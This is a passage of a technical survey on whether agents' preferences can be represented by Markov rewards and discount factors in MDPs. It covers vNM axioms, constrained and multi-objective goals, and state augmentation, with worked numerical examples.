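A q of 1/2 means the step does not reduce the weight of the future, and a q of 2/3 means it halves that weight. The designer can measure γ this way before assigning any rewards. A standard MDP fits the task only if q is the same for every step and every pair of futures. If q varies with the step but not with the futures, giving each step its own discount factor is enough. If q also varies with the futures, no assignment of rewards and discount factors to single steps can represent the designer's preferences.

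The robot that runs the same maze repeatedly fails the test for a standard MDP. Inside the maze, q might be 10/19 for every step, which gives a discount factor of 0.9. For the transition from the exit back to the entrance, q is 1, which gives a discount factor of 0. Bowling and colleagues mention such episodic problems as a case where a constant discount factor is too limited.

If the preferences satisfy the axioms, Bowling and colleagues describe how to construct the rewards. The designer ranks a set of short histories, each consisting of a single step or of the same step taken twice. For each history between the best and the worst, the designer then finds the gamble between those two that is equally good. This gives every history a utility. The reward r(t) for a step is the utility of taking it once. Taking it twice has utility r(t) + γ(t)r(t), which determines the discount factor γ(t).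 If a step has utility 3 when taken once and 4.5 when taken twice, its discount factor is 0.5. A step with zero reward needs a different second step, because repeating it has zero utility whatever γ(t) is.

With 20 combinations of observation and action, this procedure needs about 40 histories, however long the agent will run. Using so few histories relies on the axioms. The procedure would also return rewards for the traveller or the diner who dislikes repetition, but a list of single and doubled steps would not show that their preferences depend on how different steps combine. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh similarly warn that a reward function inferred from behaviour may describe an agent poorly unless the agent's preferences are known to satisfy additivity.

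Similar checks exist for objectives other than an expected sum. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that care about the whole probability distribution of their discounted total and keep a record of past rewards in the state. One of its conditions, "indifference to γ", requires that multiplying every possible total by γ not change which distribution the agent prefers. An agent that minimises the expected distance between its total and a target meets this condition if the difference between the total and the target is what gets multiplied, because shrinking all the distances by the same factor leaves their order unchanged.

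Jaquette's risk-averse agent lacks this indifference, because it becomes more willing to gamble as discounting shrinks the payoffs. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that whenever an objective lacks it, there is some MDP in which an agent that chooses the action that looks best at each step does worse than an optimal plan, even with correct information about that plan. They consider their conditions fairly easy to verify, so a designer can check before training whether planning one step at a time suits the objective.

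## Goals that break an axiom, 2021 to 2025

A goal that does not fit the standard MDP must violate one of the four vNM axioms or temporal γ-indifference. A defender of the MDP can reply that such a goal is incoherent, so it doesn't matter that rewards cannot represent it. Bowling and colleagues take this view of cyclical preferences, for example. The reply is only as strong as the case for the violated axiom, and it is much more convincing for some goals than for others.

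### A different lever in each room

Abel and colleagues consider a designer who must choose rewards that lead a learning agent to carry out a task. The designer can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. The policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. They prove that, for each of the three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward function expresses.

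The example behind the proof has two states and two actions. Bob moves between two rooms, each with a left and a right lever, and pulling either lever sends him to the other room. His task is to pull different levers in the two rooms. If LR is the policy of pulling left in the first room and right in the second, then LR and RL are acceptable, and LL and RR are not. Each room's lever contributes separately to a policy's value, so, as with the diner's varied and repetitive meals, V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR). If LR and RL tie for the highest value, LL and RR must have that value too. The same problem arises when Bob's task is to choose any direction on a grid and always move in it.

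Alice could instead let acceptable policies have different values, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. This helps with some tasks, such as the one where only RR is unacceptable. A reward of 1 for each pull of a left lever puts the other three policies above RR, although no rewards could make those three equal and still better than RR. But it does not help with the original task, because the two sums would still have to be equal.

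In some finite environments, every set of acceptable policies can be expressed. With a single room, for example, Alice can express any set by assigning a reward of 1 to each acceptable lever and 0 to the others. Abel and Ho therefore overstated the theorem when they later restated it informally as saying that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies.

To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues used the fact that a policy's value is linear in the rewards. That value is the sum of the rewards for every state-action pair, each multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy uses the pair. Each requirement that one policy have a higher value than another is therefore a linear inequality, and linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

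The basic environment in their experiments had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95, which gives 81 deterministic policies. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually with two policies in each, and measured the share of sets that rewards could express. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed. The share was below 100 per cent in nearly every setting. It fell as the sets grew larger and the policies in them became less alike, and it was higher under the relaxed demand. This is good evidence that Markov rewards are restrictive, but weaker evidence about real goals, because hardly anyone would have a goal that accepts exactly two policies picked at random from 81.

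In a second experiment, an agent crossed a small grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another, and slipped sideways on 35 per cent of its moves. Alice accepted only two very cautious policies, in which the agent never steps towards the fire and relies on slips to get past it. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes each, Q-learning quickly found one of these policies with rewards from the linear program. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. So when suitable rewards exist, the linear program can find them and a standard algorithm can learn from them.

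Bowling and colleagues say the two-lever task fails because it violates temporal γ-indifference. After a left pull in the first room, the agent prefers a right pull in the second, and after a right pull it prefers a left one. Under the axiom, adding the same first step to two futures can weaken the agent's preference between them but never reverse it, so the agent would have to prefer right to left and also left to right. The task does satisfy all four vNM axioms, since one can assign a utility of 1 to histories in which the agent pulls different levers and 0 to the others.

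Such a goal is coherent. For example, a teacher with two exam papers and two classes may want to give each class a different paper, so that the morning class cannot pass on the questions, but not care which class gets which. Including the earlier choice in the state would remove the violation, as it would for the diner who dislikes repetition.

Bowling and colleagues also object to defining a goal as a list of good policies. If intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as McCarthy thought, then a goal that already specifies the behaviour takes little intelligence to achieve. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to the teacher, whose goal is a preference about outcomes.

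Other ways of specifying goals have gaps too. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares Markov rewards with several alternatives, including linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "the agent eventually reaches A". Temporal logic can express some rankings of policies that Markov rewards can't. But a logical condition is either met or not, so in a world without chance it can sort deterministic policies into only two groups, whereas rewards can rank three or more groups.

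### What would have happened

Abel and colleagues give another example of an inexpressible task, the "steady state" case. Suppose pulling the right lever in the first room now keeps Bob there. Alice accepts only the policy of pulling right in the first room and left in the second. Pulling right in both rooms leads to the same behaviour, because Bob never enters the second room, so no rewards can give the two policies different values.

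According to Bowling and colleagues, this task violates one of their assumptions rather than one of their axioms. They assume that an agent compares policies only by the histories they produce, and these two policies produce the same histories. Pitis's axiom about unrealizable actions also excludes the task. The charge of incoherence is plausible here, since Alice insists on a difference that can never show up in Bob's behavior. She might say that she cares how he would behave in an emergency. But if an emergency has any chance of happening, the policies lead to different histories and rewards can distinguish them.

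Reasonable goals can also depend on things that never happen. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, discuss instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can follow without ever going back. They call such tasks "modal" because the tasks concern what is possible and not only what occurs.

In any one known environment, a designer can express a modal task with ordinary rewards, for example by penalising entry into each state from which there is no way back. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function does this in every environment, unless the task does not really depend on what is possible. The designer would need to know which states are dead ends, and the learning program is supposed to acquire that knowledge. Abel and colleagues had already found that, when rewards depend only on the state, a task may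 have suitable rewards in each of two environments but none that work in both.

The faulty assumption is that a history contains everything that matters. Suppose an agent walks into a room and stays there. Its history may be the same whether or not the door has locked behind it, but an agent that wants to keep its options open should care about the difference. Keeping options open is a sensible precaution. Skalse and Abate point out that a program trained in an imperfect simulation may underestimate some risks, so it may be safer to avoid both dangerous states and states from which it could quickly get into danger.

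### A limit on the average

A designer can express more with several reward functions than with one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that multidimensional rewards can characterise every set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate cases. In the two-lever task, for instance, Alice could count left pulls and require an average of exactly one per round of the two rooms. LR and RL meet this requirement, while LL averages two and RR averages zero. But a fair coin toss between LL and RR also averages one, so the gamble meets the requirement even though neither of its outcomes does.

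Constrained MDPs have the same difficulty. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of others within limits. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, suggests that the problems people want to solve are usually easiest to specify with several objectives. A delivery firm, for example, may find it easier to set a limit on accidents than to choose a penalty for each one.

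Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that this kind of goal can violate both independence and continuity. An agent chooses L or R twice, which gives four possible histories. Each history has two totals, which could be profit and a safety score.

| History | Profit | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent maximises expected profit subject to an expected safety score of at least 0, and it prefers any lottery that meets this limit to any that does not. Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, with an expected profit of 0.5 and an expected safety score of 0. Let B be LL for certain, with a profit of 1 and a safety score of −1. The agent prefers A, because B breaks the limit.

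Now suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the agent's chosen option is replaced with RR. The expected profit and safety score become 0.25 and 0.5 for A, and 0.5 and 0 for B. Both lotteries meet the limit, so the agent now prefers B, a reversal that violates the independence axiom.

For continuity, compare A with two worse options. The middle one is an even chance of LR or RR, which has no expected profit but meets the limit, and the worst is LR for certain, which breaks it. There should be some mixture of A and LR that is exactly as good as the middle option. But even the smallest chance of LR takes the expected safety score below 0, which makes the mixture worse than the middle option, while A on its own is better. (Bowling and colleagues use RR as the worst option, but by their own table RR meets the limit.)

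The constrained agent wants an even mixture of RR with LL or RL. Replacing the limit with a weight λ and maximising profit + λ × safety does not single out that mixture for any λ. If λ is below ½, the best histories are LL and RL, which break the limit. If λ is above ½, the best is RR, which earns no profit. If λ is exactly ½, those three histories and all mixtures of them tie.

Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, proved that rewards for states and actions cannot capture every goal in the wider class of convex MDPs, which includes constrained MDPs. In a convex MDP, the goal is a convex function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. For example, a cleaning robot might need to divide its time equally between two rooms. If one room gives more reward, the robot maximizes its reward by staying there, and if both give the same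 reward, every division of its time is equally good.

Whether an agent with a limit on its average is irrational depends on what the average is taken over. Before the coin toss in the example, the agent plans to choose LL if RR does not replace its choice. If the coin lands that way and the agent applies the limit afresh to its remaining options, LL is no longer allowed and the agent abandons its plan. To keep the plan, it must keep counting the safety it would have had if the coin had landed the other way. A firm with a thousand vans and a yearly limit on accidents can reasonably do this, because the coin did land the other way for about half of its vans. For a single van on a single trip, the extra safety never exists, so the charge of incoherence is much stronger.

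Skalse and Abate study goals that rank policies by their expected totals on several rewards. They prove that if a single reward function can reproduce such a ranking, with the environment and the discount factor unchanged, then a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. Like Pitis, they want the reward function to rank suboptimal policies correctly, as well as optimal ones. Their result implies that a single reward function cannot express goals that count how many thresholds a policy meets, goals that rank policies by their worst score, or, except in special cases, constrained goals.

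Maximising the smaller of two people's expected benefits can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a robot can give four hours of help to either Alice or Bob, and its goal is to maximise the smaller of their expected hours. Always helping Alice or always helping Bob scores 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives each an expected two hours and scores 2, so the robot prefers the coin toss to both policies. An agent that maximises an expected sum of rewards can never have this preference, because it values the toss at the average of the two policies. Yet many people would use a coin here because it is fair.

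### Paying for certainty

Bowling and colleagues also consider an agent that dislikes variance. A coin flip determines whether its first reward is 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It wants to maximise its mean total reward minus λ times the variance of that total, with λ = 4 in the table.

| Second reward | Total | Mean | Variance | Mean − 4 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
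| always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| same as the coin | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| opposite of the coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In general, always taking 1 scores 1.5 − λ/4 and taking the opposite of the coin scores 1, so the opposite is best whenever λ is above 2. The best choice then depends on the coin's result. If the state does not record that result, no Markov reward can reproduce the agent's behaviour, because an MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

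Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal γ-indifference, but the agent also violates independence. It prefers 2 for certain to 1 for certain, yet prefers 1 for certain to an even chance of 1 or 2. When the coin gives it 1, it turns down another 1 that it could take without giving anything up. Always taking 1 would give it at least as much however the coin landed, and sometimes more. It is hard to defend a goal that requires rejecting rewards to make the results more even.

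Other kinds of risk aversion do not have this flaw. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a reliable reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which has a mean of 5.5. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total reward makes this choice, obeys all four vNM axioms and never turns down a free reward. But if it already has 100, it takes the gamble, because the expected square root is about 10.27 with the gamble and 10.25 with the sure 5. Like many sensible people, it takes more risks when it is richer, and this violates temporal γ-indifference.

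Skalse and Abate show that rewards cannot, in general, reproduce this agent's preferences. If two reward functions with the same discount factor of at least 0.5 rank all conceivable infinite trajectories in the same order, then the discounted total under one is a positive affine transformation of the total under the other. A designer therefore cannot find new rewards whose total always equals the logarithm of the old total, or any other curved function of it that economists commonly use to model risk aversion.

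They leave open whether the discount factor has to be at least 0.5, but the result needs some lower limit. Suppose γ = 0.1 and the agent can earn 0, 1 or 3 at each step. The first difference between two trajectories then outweighs all later differences combined. Changing the 3 to a 2 therefore leaves the ranking of all trajectories the same, although the new totals are not an affine transformation of the old ones. This exception has little practical importance, since designers usually choose discount factors of 0.9 or more.

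Considering all conceivable trajectories matters more. In a tree-shaped world, where the agent never returns to an earlier state and earns its whole reward at the end, a designer can transform the total in any way by changing the final rewards. Skalse and Abate reply that this requires detailed knowledge of the world and that the new rewards would not have the same effect in a different one.

### Work and play

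In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play brings a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 a day, and work brings 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each goal fits an MDP on its own. The agent values a plan by adding up its value for both goals.

| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
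|---|---|---|---|
| play for ever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| work for ever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Seen from today, play tomorrow is worth 0.25 and work tomorrow 0.27, so the best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But an agent that replans each day with the same valuation puts off work every time and plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans by its own valuation.

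This agent violates dynamic consistency, and there is a strong case for calling it irrational, because it plays every day even though on each of those days it would rather work forever than play forever.

Pitis asks whether a better way of combining the goals would avoid the problem. Pitis assumes that each separate goal and the combined one satisfy the vNM axioms and dynamic consistency. Another assumption is Pareto indifference, which means that if two prospects are equally good under every separate goal, they are equally good under the combined one. The method must also work for any goals that satisfy the axioms, and each goal must be able to affect the combined one. In an impossibility theorem, Pitis proves that no method meets all these conditions once there are enough different policies to choose from.

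The proof relies on a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Under the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference, the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant:

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

The weights are the same in every state. Now consider two plans that the agent could follow after some first step, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in their value for the two goals once the step is over. Before the step, goal 1 multiplies its difference by its discount factor γ₁ and goal 2 by γ₂. By dynamic consistency, the combined preference must also have a single discount factor γ for that step, so

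w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

If the two plans are equally good under goal 1, D₁ is zero and γ must equal γ₂. If another pair of plans is equally good under goal 2, γ must equal γ₁. For work and play, the combined discount factor would have to be both 0.9 and 0.5. Letting the discount factor vary with the state and action, as in Pitis's earlier model, does not remove the contradiction, because it arises within a single step. If the goals share a discount factor, there is no contradiction, and a weighted sum of their rewards works as the combined reward.

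Pitis fixes this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. If both weights start at 1, the next day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts work as planned. With each further day, the weight of work grows relative to that of play. The agent needs to remember only one extra number for each goal, but its rewards now depend on its history.

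An agent that uses this remedy keeps to its plans and obeys the vNM axioms whenever it compares its options. It violates only memorylessness, and its goals are hard to call incoherent. People often care about several things with different urgency. A household robot may also have to serve a couple, Alice and Bob, who discount the future differently, and neither is making a mistake. Pitis notes that an objectively correct rate of time preference would remove the problem, but leaves open whether one exists.

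The drawback of this remedy is that the agent's first day governs all the others. If the weights represent the wishes of successive generations, the first generation decides for everyone. Pitis therefore suggests relaxing dynamic consistency a little. For example, the first generation could commit the agent for only a limited time. Playing once and then working for 30 days is already worth about 3.09 to that generation, more than working for ever, whatever happens afterwards. Alternatively, the agent could gradually replace the old weights with new ones. Both suggestions assume that an agent may reasonably give up some dynamic consistency to be fairer to its later selves or to later generations.

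### Safety before everything else

An agent that puts safety strictly before profit violates continuity but can satisfy the other axioms. Hausner proved in 1954 that without continuity, the remaining vNM axioms still lead to expected utility, except that a utility may now be a list of numbers in order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* combines this result with memorylessness and obtains the recursion

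u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

Here the reward r(e) for an event e is a list, and the multiplier Γ(e) is a matrix. All entries above the diagonal are zero, so what happens to a higher priority can affect the value of a lower one, but not the reverse.

Hausner's theorem does not determine how long the lists must be. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman settle this for a simple case by adding an axiom called "Safety First", which singles out one outcome as a disaster. For any two lotteries p and q that cannot lead to disaster, the agent must prefer q to a lottery that brings disaster with probability ε > 0 and p otherwise, however small ε is. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, lists of two numbers are enough. The agent first compares the probabilities of avoiding disaster and, if they are equal, compares expected utilities given safety.

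Such an agent counts a reward only if the whole history is safe. If a step earns a reward of 10 and the future after it has a 90 per cent chance of staying safe, the step adds 9 to the second number.

These agents behave more like ordinary MDP agents than constrained agents do. In a constrained MDP, the best policy may need to choose actions at random, and the best stationary policy may depend on where the agent starts. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that with strict priorities, some deterministic, stationary policy is best from every starting state, as in a standard MDP. This is because strict priorities violate only continuity, whereas constraints also violate independence. The proof requires the agent to discount every priority, so it does not directly cover the Safety First model, in which a disaster in ten years counts as much as one tomorrow.

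An agent with strict priorities is extreme, but it can keep to its plans and does not contradict itself. However, its lower priorities may never matter, because they only break exact ties, and these are rare when almost every real action affects the chance of a disaster. For example, a delivery robot that puts safety first might never leave the depot. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that strict priorities suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice.

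It also notes that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. The designer could use a heavy penalty for disaster, but the necessary size depends on the environment, and no finite penalty is large enough for every environment. If a risky route earns 50 more than a safe one and adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the penalty must be more than 50,000 to keep the robot on the safe route. If the added chance is 1 in a million, the penalty must be more than 50 million.

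## Can a richer state always restore the MDP?

When a goal depends on the past, as the diner's does, the usual reply is to add the relevant part of the past to the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) traces this idea, which predates the counterexamples, to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, who in 1996 extended MDPs to rewards that depend on the entire history. If such an addition is always possible, goals that seem not to fit an MDP may only need a richer state description.

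### Treating the whole history as the state

If an agent obeys the vNM axioms over finite histories, a richer state can always restore the MDP. As Bowling and colleagues pointed out, rewards equal to changes in utility add up to the utility of the whole history. If the state is the entire history, each reward depends only on the current state and the step taken from it, and the agent maximises an expected sum.

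Suppose the diner assigns utility 1 to a single meal and, as before, 3 to two different dishes and 1 to the same dish twice. The first meal then earns a reward of 1. The second earns 2 if it differs from the first and 0 if it is the same.

This sum is undiscounted, but one can use any discount factor γ without changing the total by dividing the reward for step n by γⁿ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9, the reward for a different second dish becomes 2/0.9, or about 2.22, and the discounted total is 1 + 0.9 × 2.22 = 3. With γ = 0.5, the reward becomes 4 and the total is again 3, so the discount factor no longer describes anything about the diner.

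Bowling and colleagues note that, in general, a bounded agent or observer may not be able to compute these rewards, because doing so can require a complete record of the past. If the state includes the full history, a learning program would also never visit the same state twice, so it could not use what happened in a state to improve its next choice there. Abel and colleagues considered only rewards that are Markov in a given environment, partly because history-based rewards raise the question of whether the state space must change too.

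### A model that fits everything

The easy result is also a poor argument for the MDP as a theory of rationality. An MDP whose states are histories excludes only the preferences that the vNM axioms already exclude. Additive rewards, a constant discount factor and the Markov property of rewards add no further restriction, because the modeller chose the states and rewards to satisfy them.

Even the vNM axioms no longer constrain choices if the modeller may describe outcomes in any way. Suppose a shopper takes an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple, which violates transitivity. If the state records which two fruits were on offer, a reward of 1 for each of these three choices makes them all optimal. The cycle disappears because "an apple instead of a banana" and "an apple instead of a cherry" are now different outcomes. Similarly, the robot that tosses a coin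 to decide between helping Alice and Bob no longer violates independence if the state records that a fair coin decided and fairness earns a reward.

Some of these descriptions are reasonable. A person may care about having been treated fairly, and a description of the outcome that leaves this out is incomplete. But if every apparent violation justifies adding something to the state, no behaviour counts against the model, and its fit with an agent's behaviour is no evidence that the agent is rational. Pitis makes the related point that, without strong assumptions about the structure of preferences, an observer could learn little about future behaviour from past behaviour. The reply therefore needs some limit on what the state may contain.

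### Grouping histories that make no difference

One limit is to allow only finitely many memory states. *Reward Machines* (2020) adds to the environment a small machine that changes state as events occur and determines the reward. For the diner, the machine needs to store only the last dish. It can express a history-dependent reward if the reward depends only on which of finitely many patterns the events match, and each pattern can be written as a regular expression (a formula for patterns such as "fish, then anything, then fish"). It cannot keep an unlimited count of how often the agent has reached a state.

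Pitis derives the memory from the agent's preferences. He puts two histories in the same group if they end in the same state and the agent ranks all policies the same way after either. Each group becomes one state of a new decision process. The diner's record of meals reduces to the last dish if nothing earlier affects how the diner ranks future menus.

This rule discards details that don't affect the preferences, but it can still leave a large number of states. Pitis warns that the number of groups may be uncountable even if the original world has finitely many states. (This also requires infinitely many actions, because finitely many states and actions give only countably many finite histories.) Even a countably infinite number of groups is a problem, because his proof that the weights on distant states tend to zero assumes finitely many states.

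### Haskell's smallest state

Haskell looks for the smallest addition to the physical state that lets an agent plan backwards. The agent consumes some amount in each of finitely many periods, while external events follow a Markov process that its consumption does not affect. A plan specifies consumption now and after every possible sequence of later events. The agent compares whole "life paths", each consisting of a history and a plan for the remaining periods, so it can compare the same plan after a traumatic history and after a happy one.

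The six axioms are:

- Weak order: at each date, the ranking of life paths is complete and transitive.
- Continuity: small changes in a history or plan cannot make the ranking jump.
- Dynamic consistency: if one continuation is at least as good as another after every possible next event, it is at least as good today, given the same consumption today.
- Terminal compatibility: in the last period, the ranking agrees with a given value for each complete history.
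- Compensated monotonicity: more consumption today is better if the future is equally good after every next event.
- Weak separability: today's consumption does not affect how the agent ranks risky futures whose values after each event are the same.

A further richness condition requires that every risky future have a sure equivalent that some plan can deliver without changing today's consumption. Unlike the axioms, this condition applies to a particular utility scale as well as to the preferences.

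From these assumptions Haskell derives the recursion

U(h, plan) = W(h, c, M(h, U′))

where c is consumption now, U′ is the uncertain utility of what follows, M turns it into a sure equivalent, and W combines that with the present. Both W and M may depend on the history h.

To shrink h, Haskell puts two histories in the same group if they end in the same physical state, are equally good whenever both are followed by the same plan, and stay in the same group whenever both are followed by the same consumption and next event. Without the last condition, the current group might not be enough to determine the next one.

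Haskell's test of equal goodness is stricter than Pitis's. Someone might rank all plans in the same order after a traumatic year as after a happy one, yet find every plan worse after the traumatic year. Haskell's rule would separate these two histories, which Pitis's rule would group together.

Haskell proves that his grouping is minimal. Any other summary of the past that keeps the physical state and supports a recursion for the same utilities must separate every pair of histories that his grouping separates. If the constraints on consumption also depend only on the group, and meet some technical conditions, planning backwards over groups finds a policy that no history-dependent policy can beat. If a past loan limits what the agent may spend, the state must also record the loan, even if it doesn't affect the agent's tastes. When every detail of the past matters, the smallest state can still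 be the full history.

Habit formation is a case where the state stays small. Suppose the agent enjoys consumption only to the extent that it exceeds a habit level z, and z moves halfway towards consumption in each period. Starting from a habit of 4, consuming 8 and then 6 leaves a habit of 6, and so does consuming 4 and then 8. The same plan gives the same future enjoyment after either history, so the agent only needs to remember its current habit level.

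Let enjoyment be √(c − z) and the discount factor 0.9, and give this agent 20 units to spend over two periods.

| Spending | Enjoyment now | Next habit | Enjoyment next period | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 10 | 2.00 | 8 | 1.41 | 3.27 |
| 8, then 12 | 1.41 | 7 | 2.24 | 3.43 |

The agent prefers rising consumption, whereas an agent with the reward √c would prefer the even split, by 6.01 to 5.95. But adding one number, the habit, to the state makes the problem an ordinary MDP with the reward √(c − z), expectations over events and a constant discount factor, so the standard reply succeeds completely here.

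Memory can also affect an agent's beliefs. In Haskell's "anxiety" example, recent disasters raise the agent's subjective probability of another disaster and also make the present less pleasant. An observer may be unable to tell which effect is making the agent cautious. Including anxiety in the state makes the agent's behaviour predictable, but doesn't show how much of it reflects a goal.

### A running total of past rewards

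For goals that concern the total reward, the record can be a single number called the stock. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced it in 2011 for a problem of avoiding bad outcomes, and Ávila Pires and colleagues use it for a wider class of goals. After a reward r, the stock c becomes

c′ = (c + r)/γ

Suppose an agent wants a total discounted reward of exactly 10, with γ = 0.9. It starts with a stock of −10. If it earns 1, the new stock is (−10 + 1)/0.9 = −10, so it still needs a total of 10, measured from the new date. Dividing by γ keeps the stock in the same units as future rewards.

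Ávila Pires and colleagues describe an agent that should collect exactly three apples. Without discounting, it starts with a stock of −3, gains 1 per apple and tries to finish as close to zero as possible. A designer who wants two apples can start the same agent at −2. In an experiment with the video game Pong, a single trained agent could reach various chosen scores in this way.

The apple goal becomes an ordinary MDP once the state includes the stock. The reward for a step is the reduction in the distance from zero, which is 1 for each of the first three apples and −1 for each later one. This reward is again the change in utility, but the agent can compute it from one number instead of its whole history.

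A cautious investor might want to maximise the average result in the worst 10 per cent of cases. For a plan that yields 0 with probability 5 per cent and 100 otherwise, that average is 50, so the investor would prefer a sure 60. Bäuerle and Ott showed that one can solve such problems by choosing a threshold b, starting the stock at −b, and minimising the expected shortfall below b. With the stock in the state, the agent can keep using the threshold it chose at the start. Each threshold's score is b minus ten times the minimised shortfall, and the threshold with the highest score gives the best plan. For the risky plan, b = 100 gives 100 − 10 × (0.05 × 100) = 50, which matches the average above.

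Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that rewards based on the state and stock can replace such an objective only if the objective is the expected value of some function of the total and has the "indifference to γ" described earlier. Recording the discounted total so far and the current power of γ, instead of the stock, works for agents that lack this indifference, such as Jaquette's.

### Planning without a sum of rewards

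A state can contain everything an agent needs for planning even if the agent's objective is not an expected sum. Haskell's recursion allows this because his axioms do not include independence, so M need not be an average, and W need not be a sum either. In one of his examples, Epstein and Zin's agent, preferences require no memory and the physical state is enough for backward planning. Except in special cases, though, this agent does not maximise an expected discounted sum.

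Recording more past events in the state does not make an MDP fit such an agent. The person in the Kreps–Porteus example prefers to learn the result of a coin toss late, and values a probability p of winning next year's draw at √p, so a 25 per cent chance is worth 0.5 to them and a 50 per cent chance about 0.71. If rewards depended only on the result and when the person learned it, the 50 per cent chance would have to be worth twice as much as the 25 per cent chance. Only a state that also recorded the odds could reproduce these values, and adding the odds is the same unlimited redescription that made the shopper's cycle disappear.

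Ávila Pires and colleagues give a second example, in which all plans that might end with a negative total are unacceptable and equally bad. In a task with a fixed end and no discounting, the agent can easily plan backward. It marks each final combination of state and stock as safe if the stock is not negative, then marks an earlier combination as safe if some action leads only to safe ones. Yet no reward can reproduce this ranking, because an expected sum would put an even chance of a safe or an unsafe result halfway between the two, whereas this agent considers it as bad as the unsafe result.

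### What a principled choice of state requires

A principled state would follow from a rule that the modeller fixed before checking whether the result was an MDP. Pitis and Haskell give such rules, which stop a modeller from adding memory that the agent's preferences do not depend on.

That restriction matters for the cliff walker, whose discount factor is 0.5 for staying on the high path and 0.875 for staying on the middle one. No MDP with three states reproduces the walker's utilities, but one with a richer state does. The richer state includes a weight that starts at 1 and is multiplied by Γ/0.9 at each step. If each reward is the walker's original reward times the current weight, a constant discount factor of 0.9 gives the same totals as before. The rewards on the high path are 25, 13.9, 7.7 and so on, with a discounted total of 50, and those on the middle path are all 0.

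But the walker ranks futures the same way whether the weight is 1 or 0.3, because the weight multiplies the value of every future by the same number. Pitis's rule therefore removes the weight from the state, and without it the discount factor has to vary again.

The agent that divides its days between work and play, by contrast, does need to remember the relative weight of its two goals, because that decides what it should do next. With this ratio in the state, an ordinary MDP can represent its choices. The discount factor can be 0.9 or 0.5, depending on whether the modeller fixes the weight of work or the weight of play at 1, so even this successful repair does not identify a rate at which the agent discounts the future.

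Both grouping rules take the agent's preferences as given, so they keep every distinction the agent makes, sensible or not. They would keep the diner's record of yesterday's dish and the shopper's record of which fruit was turned down. The diner can explain that the same meal is less enjoyable the second time, but the shopper still needs to explain why an apple is better when the alternative was a banana. Judging that explanation requires a view about what is worth caring about.

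## Do the axioms bind every rational agent?

A representation theorem shows what an agent is like if it obeys certain axioms. It gives no reason to obey them, and someone who dislikes the conclusion can always reject an axiom. Showing that such a person is irrational takes a further argument, usually that breaking the axiom makes an agent do badly by its own standards.

The best-known argument of this type is the money pump. Suppose the shopper who takes an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one they prefer. Starting with an apple, they pay to exchange it for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple. They now have an apple again, but three fewer pennies.

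Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, doubts that money pumps are a serious danger, because people would notice and stop trading, and competition between exploiters would keep the losses small. But even one round leaves a person with less money and nothing in return, so the money pump is still a good argument for transitivity, though the other axioms are harder to defend.

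### Completeness and incomparable options

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference at all. A small bonus can reveal the difference. Someone who is indifferent between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea will choose the mountains if the hotel there adds a free dinner, but a person who cannot compare the two holidays may still be unable to after the dinner is added.

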